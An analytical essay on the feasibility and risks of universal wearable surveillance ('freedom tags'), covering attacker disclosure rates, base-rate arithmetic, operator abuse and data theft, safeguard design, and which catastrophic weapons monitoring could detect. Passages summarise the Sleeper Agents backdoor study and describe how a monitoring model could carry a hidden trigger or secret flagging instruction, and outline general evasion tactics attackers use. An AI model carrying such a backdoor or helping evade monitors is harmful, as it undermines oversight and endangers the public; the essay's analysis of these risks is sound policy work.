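The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, worked alone and lived in a Montana cabin without electricity or a telephone. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. The FBI identified him only after he persuaded newspapers to publish his long essay against industrial society and his brother recognised the ideas and the style.

Moving to another channel can also backfire. EncroChat sold encrypted phones that many European criminals used to arrange drug deals and violence. In 2020 French and Dutch police gained access to the network and collected messages for more than two months. Users had written openly because they trusted the phones. By 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests, or about one for every nine users. Such criminals were thousands of times more common on the network than in the general population.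 The example may not apply to someone working alone, who doesn't need to talk to suppliers and customers as these criminals did.

Avoiding phones would not help an attacker who had to wear a freedom tag, because the tag would film the wearer everywhere. Attackers would then have more reason to hide their preparations inside legitimate work. A microbiologist with a good reason to grow a dangerous germ could do most of the work in full view of the camera. But this route takes years of training, and colleagues may notice something the software misses.

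Attackers can also split the work so that no single step looks suspicious. Dividing it among several people is highly risky because any of them might talk. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) cites research on 476 terrorist incidents in the United States, which found that groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as people working alone. A lone attacker can instead spread the work over time. To detect this, the system would have to connect events many months apart, which gives the state a reason to keep long records of everybody.

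Other attackers might shorten their preparations. This would reduce the lead time, the time between the first observable step of an attack and the point at which nobody can stop it. With today's weapons, a quick attack usually does much less damage. If monitoring made somebody abandon a pathogen and use a knife instead, it would prevent most of the harm. That benefit disappears in the "easy nukes" scenario, where the most destructive weapon is also one of the quickest to prepare.

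Finally, an attacker could run an AI model on a private computer, where no company checks the conversations. The tag's camera would still capture the screen. Without tags, the state would have to rely on developers leaving dangerous knowledge out of the models they release, and on noticing the physical steps the attacker takes next.

### How often attackers give themselves away

Most of the attackers whom researchers have studied were not very careful. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists, including some who never carried out their plans. In 79 per cent of cases other people knew of the person's extremist beliefs, and in 64 per cent family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, summarises the common view that lone attackers are harder to catch than groups because they leave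 few traces, but those traces can still include a confession to a friend.

Schuurman and colleagues studied 55 lone actors in more detail. They found that 86 per cent had told others about their convictions and 26 per cent had revealed a specific plan. Only 26 per cent were known to have taken steps to keep the plot secret, and most stored their weapons at home without trying to hide them. During the preparations, the authorities already suspected 27 per cent of the actors of being involved in terrorism.

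*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), the FBI's research on people who open fire in public places, found a somewhat lower rate of disclosure. It used police files on 63 attackers in the United States. Of these, 56 per cent had revealed to a third party that they intended to commit violence, including seven of the eight who were under 18. No bystander reported these disclosures to the police, although people had reported 41 per cent of the shooters for some kind of worrying behaviour.

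These findings support a system that listens to everyone, because friends and relatives kept the warnings to themselves. Something the shooter said aloud had worried people in 95 per cent of cases, while online behaviour had done so in only 16 per cent. A microphone worn around the neck would have recorded many warnings that software reading messages would have missed.

Another FBI study covered 52 lone terrorists who attacked in the United States between 1972 and 2015. According to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019), 96 per cent of them produced writings or videos for others to see. Such material can help prevent an attack only if someone sees it beforehand. The share of cases in which at least one other person knew about the planning or preparation is more useful, and the trade publication HSToday puts it at a quarter.

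These percentages don't show what share of attackers a monitoring system would catch, because software would have to distinguish the attackers from everybody else who says similar things. The FBI did not compare most of the shooters' behaviour with the general population's. Case studies have the same problem. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) found that the man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 had shown 72 per cent of the warning signs on a standard list, but they already knew what he had done when they looked for the signs.

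### Would people capable of mass destruction behave the same way?

The samples probably make attackers look more careless than they are. Schuurman and colleagues chose mainly cases with plenty of information about the planning, and the FBI included only 63 of 160 shootings, partly because the other files didn't contain enough background information. Attackers who left few traces are the most likely to be missing from both samples. About a quarter of Schuurman's sample were arrested before they could attack, and some may be in the study only because they talked.

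People planning a catastrophic attack could also have different motives from mass shooters. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly half of 170 mass shooters had revealed their plans. Those who did were more likely to be suicidal or to have received counselling, so the paper suggests that the disclosure may be a cry for help. Most of the active shooters the FBI studied had a personal grievance, such as a lost job or a failed relationship. Somebody who spends two years developing a pathogen may not want anyone to intervene.

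*The Base Rate Study* found that lone-actor terrorists were more likely than the general population to have criminal convictions, low self-control and no job, and less likely to have been to university. The evidence on education is mixed, though, since three-quarters of the 52 lone terrorists the FBI studied had completed at least some college. A gun requires so little skill that a careless person can kill many people with it. Most careless people would fail with a more difficult weapon, so those who succeeded would mostly be patient and competent. The existing studies are therefore a better guide to who would use "easy nukes" than to who could build a pathogen.

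There is some evidence that deadlier attackers are less discreet. *Are the Deadliest Mass Shootings Preventable?* (Lankford, Adkins and Madfis, 2019) examined the 15 deadliest public mass shootings in the United States between March 1998 and February 2018. In 13 of them, or 87 per cent, an attacker had revealed violent thoughts or intentions, compared with 52 per cent of other active shooters. People had reported worrying behaviour to the police before 80 per cent of the deadliest shootings, compared with 34 per cent for the others.

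This is a good reason to doubt that the most dangerous people are always the quietest. But investigators look much harder for warnings after a massacre, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers also found no disclosure of violent intent before the deadliest of the 15, the Las Vegas shooting of 2017. Schuurman and colleagues regard Kaczynski and Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, as unusually careful and among the most dangerous lone attackers. There are too few cases involving weapons of mass destruction, such as Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters, to calculate a rate.

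Even on the favourable figures, many attackers would say nothing about their plans, and the system would have to recognise them by their actions. If the world had 8,200 attackers and 56 per cent revealed their intentions, about 3,600 would not. At the higher rate for the 15 deadliest shootings, the number would be about 1,100.

### When a gap is itself an alarm

Supporters of compulsory monitoring have a strong reply to much of this, which is that disappearing from view would itself be suspicious if everyone had to wear a tag. Today a person can stay offline without attracting attention because many innocent people do. Even so, once the courier had led the CIA to bin Laden's house, analysts became more suspicious because such a large and expensive building had no telephone or internet connection. Under compulsory tagging, Kaczynski could not have spent years in an unmonitored cabin without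 the state noticing that he was missing.

A world that could afford the tags could also afford to check on wearers whose batteries died, which is the easiest case to handle. If one tag in a thousand failed each day, a five-minute call to each affected wearer would take about 139,000 full-time staff worldwide. If 1 per cent did not answer, and two officers spent two hours looking for each of them, the searches would need another 67,000 officers.

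It is harder to tell which gaps matter. If failures were random, about 3 per cent of people, or 243 million, would have at least one gap in a month. Even if all 8,200 attackers were preparing that month and each needed a gap, only about one in 30,000 people with a gap would be an attacker. Most people with a gap would have a believable explanation, and an attacker might have one too.

Repeated gaps would be much better evidence. If failures were random, only about 33,000 innocent people would lose coverage on three or more days in a month. If every attacker had to lose coverage that often, one in five people with repeated gaps would be an attacker, and the police could investigate them all thoroughly.

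But failures would affect some people repeatedly, such as those with old batteries or poor mobile coverage and those who worked in mines or at sea. If this applied to one person in a thousand, 8.2 million innocent people would have repeated gaps, and only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be an attacker. An attacker who already lived or worked somewhere with poor coverage would not stand out. The state could reduce the problem by replacing batteries and installing more sensors, at extra cost.

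Blind spots would be even more common, because clothing and darkness would constantly block the cameras of working tags. If each wearer caused one such alert a day, checking them would take 140 million reviewers, as in any system with daily alerts. The operators would have to ignore short interruptions, so these alerts would work only against preparations that take longer than the interruptions they ignore.

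Refusal by innocent people may be the most serious difficulty. Some would refuse a tag for religious or political reasons, and others because they disliked being filmed. If 1 per cent of the world's population refused, that would be 82 million people, about seven times as many as are now in prison. Even if every attacker were among them, only one refuser in 10,000 would be an attacker. If only one innocent person in 100,000 refused, and every attacker still did, about one refuser in eleven would be an attacker, and refusal would be a very useful warning sign. Refusal therefore works best as a warning sign after almost everybody has accepted the system. Until then, the state would have to let millions of people go unwatched or use force against them, and some of the people it most wanted to watch might move to a country without tags.

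## Abuse by operators and theft by outsiders

Some people would refuse a freedom tag because they distrusted whoever controlled its camera. An employee might use the system to follow a former partner. The agency that runs it might search for people it has no right to investigate. An outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service, might steal the recordings. These dangers need different remedies, since the threat of dismissal may deter an employee but not a foreign spy.

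### Employees who spy on people they know

In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) listed 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers. In at least eight of these cases, they had spied on a spouse, partner or ex. Over about five years, one man monitored nine phone numbers belonging to foreign women. The investigation began after a woman he was sleeping with told another government employee that she thought he was listening to her calls.

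Five of the 12 cases came to light through the employee's own admission or a polygraph test, in one case seven years later. Reviews of search logs exposed another four, one of them four days after a new user looked up his former girlfriend's email addresses. Seven of the 12 employees retired or resigned before the agency could punish them. The true number of cases is probably higher than 12, which is very few for such a large agency over a decade. If log reviews missed employees who later gave themselves away, they probably also missed others who were never caught.

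Licence-plate cameras give many more Americans a similar power. Flock Safety has more than 120,000 cameras and 140,000 active users, and an officer can look up a car's movements without a warrant. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) found that authorities had charged at least 50 officers with misusing plate readers or accused them of it. Investigators said that 26 of them had tracked partners, former partners, those people's new partners, or women they wanted to meet. Search logs show that a police chief in Georgia looked up his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. The ex-girlfriend had a mechanic search her car for trackers three times before the chief told her he had used Flock.

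Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases, or about one case for every 3,000 active users. The number of known cases has grown quickly since. By the autumn, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, listed 279 incidents involving plate readers, though these include camera errors and wrongful stops as well as deliberate misuse.

### How many abusers a larger system would have

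If one reviewer in a thousand misused the system each year, a workforce of 380,000 would include 380 abusers. If each ran 600 improper searches, as many as the Georgia police chief ran, the total would be 228,000. Checking one alert per person per day would take 140 million reviewers, and at the same rate 140,000 of them would misuse the system each year.

One in a thousand is a guess, and it is higher than the documented rate for Flock, which also covers several years. But the documented rate is certainly too low, because most victims have no way of knowing that someone has looked them up. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) reviewed dozens of stalking cases and found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few. Most emerged because victims complained, usually about stalking in general.

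More cases also come to light when someone looks for them. In April 2026 Flock introduced software that flags suspicious searches, such as repeated searches for one car or searches by off-duty officers. The software was voluntary at first, but Flock now requires it, according to the local news outlet KQ2. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports that by August there were dozens of cases in Georgia alone, some of which began with these audits. Savannah fired six police employees that month, and its mayor said that the safeguards had worked. They did work, but late. Investigators in another Georgia county found that an officer had misused the system in both 2024 and 2025.

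An abusive freedom officer could do far more harm than an abusive Flock user, who sees only where a car has been. A tag would let the officer watch a former partner at home and listen to their conversations.

### Improper searches as part of the job

The FBI's searches of Section 702 data show how a whole agency can misuse surveillance without anyone having a private motive. The data contains foreign targets' messages, including their conversations with Americans, and FBI agents can search it using an American's name, phone number or email address.

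In an opinion published in May 2023, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. Agents had looked up 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd. They had also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although the Justice Department thought that only eight of the search terms were sufficiently connected to foreign influence. Many agents seem to have misunderstood the rules or applied them too loosely, so punishing a few of them would not have fixed the problem.

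The FBI changed its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data, which it had previously searched by default. Congress added further rules in 2024. It banned most searches intended only to find evidence of a crime, and required penalties for agents who break the rules and for their supervisors, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). (ODNI is the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

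The official figures in *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* show a fall of 94 per cent in searches for Americans between 2022 and 2025:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the FBI followed the newest rules 98.5 per cent of the time, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. If that rate applied to every search in 2025, about 110 searches would have broken the rules. The Board also worried that the reforms might have made agents reluctant to run proper searches. In a system meant to stop catastrophic attacks, an agent who is afraid of breaking a rule might not follow up a real lead.

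The figure for 2024 is too low. In August of that year, Justice Department officials discovered that the FBI had a filtering tool that let agents search the data without anyone counting or auditing the searches. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. The Brennan Center argues that nobody can now know the true number for 2024 or take the reported improvement in compliance at face value. The apparent rise in 2025 may partly reflect searches that agents would previously have made with the tool.

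The abuses may not be over. Senator Wyden (2026), a Democrat who has long criticised the programme, wrote to other senators that the court had issued a secret opinion on 17 March 2026 describing "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May, but it refused. Without the opinion, outsiders cannot tell whether the abuses involved a few searches or a new version of the earlier problem.

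### When someone steals the data

A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that the police can carry out wiretaps. In 2024, investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into several of these companies and reached systems used for court-ordered surveillance. That November, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about law-enforcement requests. A list of wiretap targets is especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it can reveal which of its own spies the FBI has discovered.

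The Shanghai police records seem to have been much easier to steal. In summer 2022 an anonymous seller offered what they said was data on a billion Chinese citizens for 10 bitcoin, then worth about $200,000. The seller published a sample containing names, addresses, identity numbers and details of police cases, and journalists confirmed some entries by phoning the people named. Security researchers found that a page for managing the database had been open on the internet without a password for more than a year. Chinese authorities did not confirm the leak, so the billion figure rests mostly on the seller's claim.

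The seller advertised about 23 terabytes of data, or roughly 23 kilobytes per person. A minute-by-minute written record from a freedom tag would take up about 105 megabytes per person per year, more than 4,500 times as much. But a thief would not need everyone's record. A year of records for 10,000 politicians, judges and military officers would fit on a one-terabyte drive if slightly compressed, and could supply blackmail material for decades.

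Outsiders can also gain access to surveillance data without stealing it. Pflugerville, Texas, shut down its Flock cameras after a resident's public records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data, according to the Institute for Justice.

Would-be attackers who obtained a stolen copy of the monitoring data could learn where coverage was poor and which innocent explanations reviewers accepted.

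### What AI changes

Bostrom proposes supervising freedom officers, and AI makes this kind of employee supervision much easier. A language model could read every search as it happened, compare the stated reason with the case file, and check whether the reviewer knew the person being searched for. Human auditors could do this for only a small sample of searches.

Finding abusive reviewers is also much easier than finding attackers, because abusers are a thousand times more common among reviewers than attackers are in the general population. Suppose auditing software flagged 99 per cent of abusers and 0.1 per cent of honest reviewers each year. In the general population, those error rates produced about a thousand false alarms for every attacker caught. Among 380,000 reviewers, the software would flag 376 abusers and 380 honest people, so about half of its flags would be correct.

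On the other hand, a government that needs fewer staff has fewer people who might refuse an order or reveal it. Edward Snowden, who revealed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013, was a contractor for the agency. In 2014, 43 veterans of Israel's eavesdropping unit said they would no longer take part in its work against Palestinians. On the night the Berlin Wall opened, Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer in charge of passport control at one crossing, let the crowd through without orders. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, warns that automation removes the limit that staff numbers place on the government.

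Suppose each person who knows about an illegal programme has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. If 5,000 people know, the chance that at least one exposes it that year is more than 99 per cent. If only 50 know, it is about 5 per cent.

This human check was never very reliable. Most Stasi officers obeyed for decades, and Jäger acted when the state was already collapsing. Police would still have to make arrests and could refuse, but they might not know why the software had chosen a suspect. A developer could train a model to refuse unlawful orders, though a government could retrain it or use another.

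Someone could also tamper with the model that analyses the recordings. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A monitoring model with a similar hidden trigger could pass ordinary tests and still ignore anyone wearing a particular badge.

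A simpler change would be to add a line to the model's instructions to flag people who attended opposition meetings. The model could then check every citizen at once. Search logs might show nothing unusual, because no employee would have searched for anybody. The operators would therefore have to log changes to the model and its instructions as carefully as they log searches.

### How the safeguards work

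Suppose a reviewer wants to watch a flagged person's recordings from the previous week. A well-designed system could control the request in five steps:

1. **Purpose-bound access.** The reviewer has to link the request to an open case. The software releases only the hours that the case requires, and access ends when the case closes.
2. **Two-person approval.** A second official, ideally from another organisation, has to agree before the software releases anything. At the NSA, for example, a lawyer has to approve an American's identifier before an analyst uses it to search the content of Section 702 messages, and the Justice Department later reviews every approval.
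3. **Tamper-evident logs.** The software records who asked, what they saw and why. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry would break the chain. Outside bodies keep copies of the latest fingerprint, which stops the operator from secretly rewriting the whole log.
4. **Independent audit.** Inspectors from outside the agency compare the log with the case files and with what the reviewer actually did.
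5. **Deletion.** The system automatically erases recordings after a fixed period unless a court orders it to keep them.

Each step has failed somewhere or has an obvious weakness. A stated purpose is useless if nobody checks it. According to the Institute for Justice, the entries "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 Flock searches in Norfolk, Virginia, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. A false reason can also look ordinary. A North Carolina officer accused of tracking her boyfriend's ex-wife listed most of her 31 searches as motor vehicle infractions, the local police chief said in ABC7's *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras*.

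A second official may approve requests without reading them, or as a favour to a colleague. Logs can attribute a search to the wrong person. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used another officer's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Deletion is the only one of the five steps that limits the damage after a theft, but detecting an attacker who prepares slowly requires keeping records for a long time.

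*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, for catching operators who give false reasons. Fujii imagines streets with enough cameras to follow everyone continuously. Before a city's AI system can release any result, its operator must declare which cameras and hours the result covers and what it is for. An independent "Recorder" checks the declaration against the law and enters its decision in a tamper-resistant ledger. The Recorder cannot see the footage, so it adds no threat to privacy, but it also cannot tell whether the declaration is true. Unannounced audits therefore compare some declarations with what the system released.

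Fujii wants the expected penalty to exceed the expected benefit of misuse. If auditors checked one request in 100 at random and always recognised a false reason, someone who made 600 improper requests would almost certainly be caught. The chance of being caught would fall to 27 per cent for someone who made 31 and 1 per cent for someone who made one. To deter that last person, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times as large as the benefit of the search. Random audits are therefore much better at stopping obsessive stalking than at stopping a single search for a politician's secret. AI auditors that checked every request would narrow this gap.

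The scheme also has limits that more audits would not remove. An operator who bypasses the firewall leaves no record in the ledger, and the Recorder might come under the influence of the operators it supervises. If the law is discriminatory, the system may enforce it as written.

### Who appoints the auditors

All these safeguards work best on people who have a boss. The Georgia police chief ran the department his victim would normally have complained to. In Illinois, another chief resigned after allegedly using Flock to follow his ex-wife and telling other officers to track her too. These men controlled only small departments, and outside agencies could still investigate them.

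A national government has fewer outsiders to fear, but Sania and colleagues found that centralised AI systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. In scattered systems, responsibility is spread among so many organisations that none has to answer for the whole. In Flock's network, for example, thousands of police forces set their own rules.

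Even the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board depends on the president for its membership. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum. The Board published its finding of 98.5 per cent compliance at the FBI the following year. The figure may well be accurate, but the public has less reason to trust an auditor whose members the president can dismiss.

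A government could misuse a High-tech Panopticon without changing any of the rules for its employees, by replacing the people who approve searches and inspect the logs. The software would still catch reviewers who stalked their former partners, but it would record searches targeting the political opposition as properly authorised.

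## Which catastrophic threats monitoring people could detect

The risk of a government misusing a High-tech Panopticon would be easier to accept if the system reliably stopped catastrophic attacks, but how well it could do so depends on the weapon.

Bostrom asks how long an attacker needs, how observable the steps are, and whether they differ from permitted behaviour. Whether watching people is the best method also depends partly on whether the attack requires something scarce that the state could guard instead, and whether anyone can still limit the harm once the attack has begun. The table gives rough answers to these questions for weapons that exist or seem close.

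| Threat | Preparation | Visible to a camera? | Different from permitted activity? | Chokepoint? | Stoppable once begun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Months to years | Yes | Hardly, if a biologist does it | Synthetic DNA, partly | Sometimes, if defences are ready |
| Chemical weapon | Months | Yes | Usually, on a large scale | Some ingredients | Partly; the harm stays local |
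| Nuclear bomb | Years | Yes | Yes | Plutonium or enriched uranium | No |
| Radiological weapon | Weeks to months | Yes | Usually | Licensed radioactive sources | Largely, by evacuation and clean-up |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Hours to weeks | Only on the screen | Often not | The AI provider, unless the model runs privately | Often, by disconnecting and restoring systems |
| Armed drones | Days to months | Yes | Yes, once armed | Explosives, partly | Sometimes, in flight |
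| Dangerous AI system | Months to build, minutes to release | Only on the screen | Often not | Large computing clusters | Not after copies spread |

### How much warning an attacker gives

Lead time is useful only once the preparations start to look suspicious. If someone works on an attack for 200 days but does nothing unusual until the last two, the authorities have two days to notice, review the recordings and reach the right address.

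Past terrorists varied a great deal in how long they took to prepare. The University of Arkansas's *Research Reveals Patterns of Terrorist Preparation* describes an environmental group of about 20 people, called The Family, that did 85 per cent of its preparation within six days of an attack. International terrorists tended to take more than six months, and carried out three times as many preparatory activities as environmental terrorists. A daily check that would catch 99 per cent of attackers who need 30 days to prepare would catch only 60 per cent of those who need six days.

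Lone attackers leave fewer preparations to notice than groups do, and although they make up only 6 per cent of terrorists in the United States, they carry out 25 per cent of the incidents, according to START (2014), a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. START also reports that an average of more than 1,900 days passes between a lone terrorist's first preparatory act and arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. This does not show that the police have more time to prevent a lone attack, because the average includes time after the first attack. If a bomber strikes repeatedly for ten years before being arrested, all ten years count towards the average.

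However, START (2016) found that the fewer people took part in the preparations, the less often a plot succeeded. Helpers might give a plot away, but they also seem to make it more likely to succeed.

This evidence comes mostly from attacks with guns, fire and ordinary bombs. The 52 lone terrorists in the FBI's study killed 258 people in total, according to HSToday. A weapon that could kill millions would normally take more work, which is one reason to expect more warning.

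### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo gave years of warning before it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The cult had thousands of members, a great deal of money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, but its biological attacks failed. One general reason such programmes go wrong is that secrecy forces leaders to take their subordinates' results on trust, according to a review on Eukaryote Writes Blog of a book by the weapons researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

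The cult was not very secretive in practice. In November 1989 a lawyer who was helping members' families disappeared with his wife and baby son, and a relative found an Aum badge in their flat. Cult members had murdered all three. In the summer of 1993, people in the Kameido district of Tokyo complained about a foul smell from the cult's building. Officials asked to look inside, but the cult refused. Members were spraying anthrax bacteria from the roof. They had used a strain from an animal vaccine, and there is no record of anyone catching the disease. Scientists identified the bacteria only years later, from a stored sample.

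On 27 June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against it. Eight people died, one of them many years later. The police concentrated on Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had called for help and kept chemicals at home. He was innocent, and his wife was among the victims.

Within weeks, people living near the cult's compound below Mount Fuji complained of fumes. Police scientists later found traces of sarin in soil from the area, and a national newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. In February, members abducted the brother of a woman who had left the cult, and detectives traced a hired van to the group. The police planned a raid for 22 March. The cult expected one and attacked the subway on 20 March, apparently to disrupt the investigation. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands.

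Freedom tags would probably have exposed this plot, because dozens of people knew about the chemical plant and had to talk to each other to run it. But the police already had strong clues, and 266 days passed between the two sarin attacks. Separate regional forces held different pieces of evidence, officers were wary of raiding a registered religious organisation, and Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until April 1995. The same problems could have delayed a response to a tag's alert.

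The planned raid also shows that lead time can shrink when suspects notice an investigation. Freedom officers who called a plotter to ask for an explanation could alert the plotter and shorten the lead time in the same way.

Chokepoint monitoring might have worked as well as tags, because the cult used companies it controlled to buy chemicals in industrial quantities, which few religious groups have reason to do. Mass killing with chemicals requires large amounts because a chemical does not multiply after its release. A chemical attack on one crowded place could be terrible, but killing 15 per cent of humanity this way would require a whole industry to produce the chemicals.

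### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

After nearly seven years, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines there for two decades, had a security clearance, and helped the FBI examine the letters. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in his care and pointed to the late nights he had spent alone in the laboratory shortly before the letters went out. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

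There are serious doubts about this conclusion. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. More than a hundred people may have had access to material from the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues did not believe he could have prepared the powder unnoticed. The FBI had earlier focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a $5.8 million settlement.

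If the FBI was right about Ivins, a tag would have filmed months of suspicious activity, but software could not have treated growing anthrax as a warning sign because that was part of his job. Putting powder into envelopes was not, but he might have done that only hours before he posted the letters. A microphone might have picked up an earlier warning. An expert panel that studied his medical records reported in 2011 that, the year before the attacks, he had told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman.

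If the FBI was wrong, the late nights had an innocent explanation, and an alert about them would have sent investigators to the wrong man while the attacker remained free.

Monitoring the people with access to the flask would have been much easier than monitoring the whole country. If one of a hundred people with access was the attacker, the base rate was 10,000 times Bostrom's one in a million. Requiring a second person in the room, putting cameras on the benches and keeping a strict record of samples would have affected only those hundred people. After the letters arrived, doctors could also limit the harm, because anthrax does not normally spread between people and antibiotics, which about 10,000 people were offered, work if patients take them early.

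### Which attackers could start a pandemic

An insider with one dangerous sample poses a different problem from a stranger who wants to make a pathogen that spreads. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model to compare such attackers. In the model, an actor must complete several independent steps to carry out an attack. Actors with more "power", such as money, skill and staff, are more likely to complete each step, but there are far fewer of them.

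Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 20 per cent chance of completing any given step, and ten powerful ones have a 90 per cent chance. If they all tried, the expected number of successes would be:

| Steps in the attack | Weak actors who succeed | Powerful actors who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |

These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the paper's main results. When an attack has many steps, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are much more numerous. As technology removes steps, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. The hardest step affects the results most. If one of the three steps gave weak actors a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and powerful actors an even chance, the expected successes in the last row would fall to 0.4 for weak actors and 4 for powerful ones.

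The model does not determine how many steps a real attack has, and biologists disagree about this. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that establishing whether a new organism will spread through a population is vastly harder than the other steps. Nobody can calculate this from the organism's design, because it depends mostly on the people and places the organism meets. Testing would be slow and expensive, and better AI would not supply the missing data. On this view, only a well-funded programme that intended harm could produce a new agent capable of a global catastrophe, and it would leave a lot of evidence for intelligence agencies to find. Montague therefore opposes broad restrictions on biologists.

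The blog post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes nearly the opposite view. It attributes most of the risk to the many people with few resources who might use biological weapons if technology made them accessible. It recommends DNA screening, safeguards on AI models and more intelligence work.

Montague's argument is strongest for entirely new organisms, because Montague expects doctors to recognise and contain known ones, such as smallpox, more easily. Containment depends on vaccines being ready and governments acting quickly. Righetti is also less reassuring, estimating that a released virus would have about a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Both estimates rest on judgement, since nobody has carried out such an attack.

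If Montague is right, freedom tags would do little against the worst pandemics, because the likeliest culprit would be a government or someone it protected. The case for monitoring individuals is much stronger if the blog post is right.

### What AI has changed in the laboratory

The best experiment on whether AI helps amateur biologists found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Their tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

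Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on most intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial had so few successes that it could have missed an important effect. Within its margin of error, AI could have multiplied the success rate by as much as 2.6, raising it from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent. Righetti's more dangerous scenario involves a rise of about 10 percentage points among science graduates attempting a harder task. The trial makes a rise that large look unlikely for mid-2025 models but does not quite exclude it.

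Those models are also well behind today's. Scale Labs reports a study in which novices with AI beat trained experts on several biosecurity benchmarks, but they worked only on computers and didn't handle cells. Another post, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that how much AI helps untrained people is the wrong thing to measure if the concern is human extinction. A trained biologist needs less teaching and attracts less suspicion.

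Detection depends heavily on which of these groups AI helps. On Righetti's current estimates, about two-thirds of expected attempts by people able to succeed would come from some 150,000 biologists with laboratory PhDs. They make up one person in 55,000 worldwide, few enough for employers and regulators to watch at work. If AI taught laboratory skills and helped to plan attacks, the biologists' share would fall to about a fifth, and most of the danger would come from hundreds of millions of other people. The strongest current argument for universal monitoring is that nobody could then list the likely attackers in advance.

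Tags would also work better against novices than against professionals. The volunteers in the trial spent up to 39 sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, and about 19 out of 20 still failed. An amateur attempting the same work in a spare room would produce months of unusual activity that cameras could record. At present such places can escape notice. Righetti notes that officials found an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, because of a building violation, not because anyone had recognised what it was.

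### Attacks that take hours

Cyberattacks have changed much faster. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no way in left on purpose. The institute took five months to build the network. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke in on all 12 attempts without human help.

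*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

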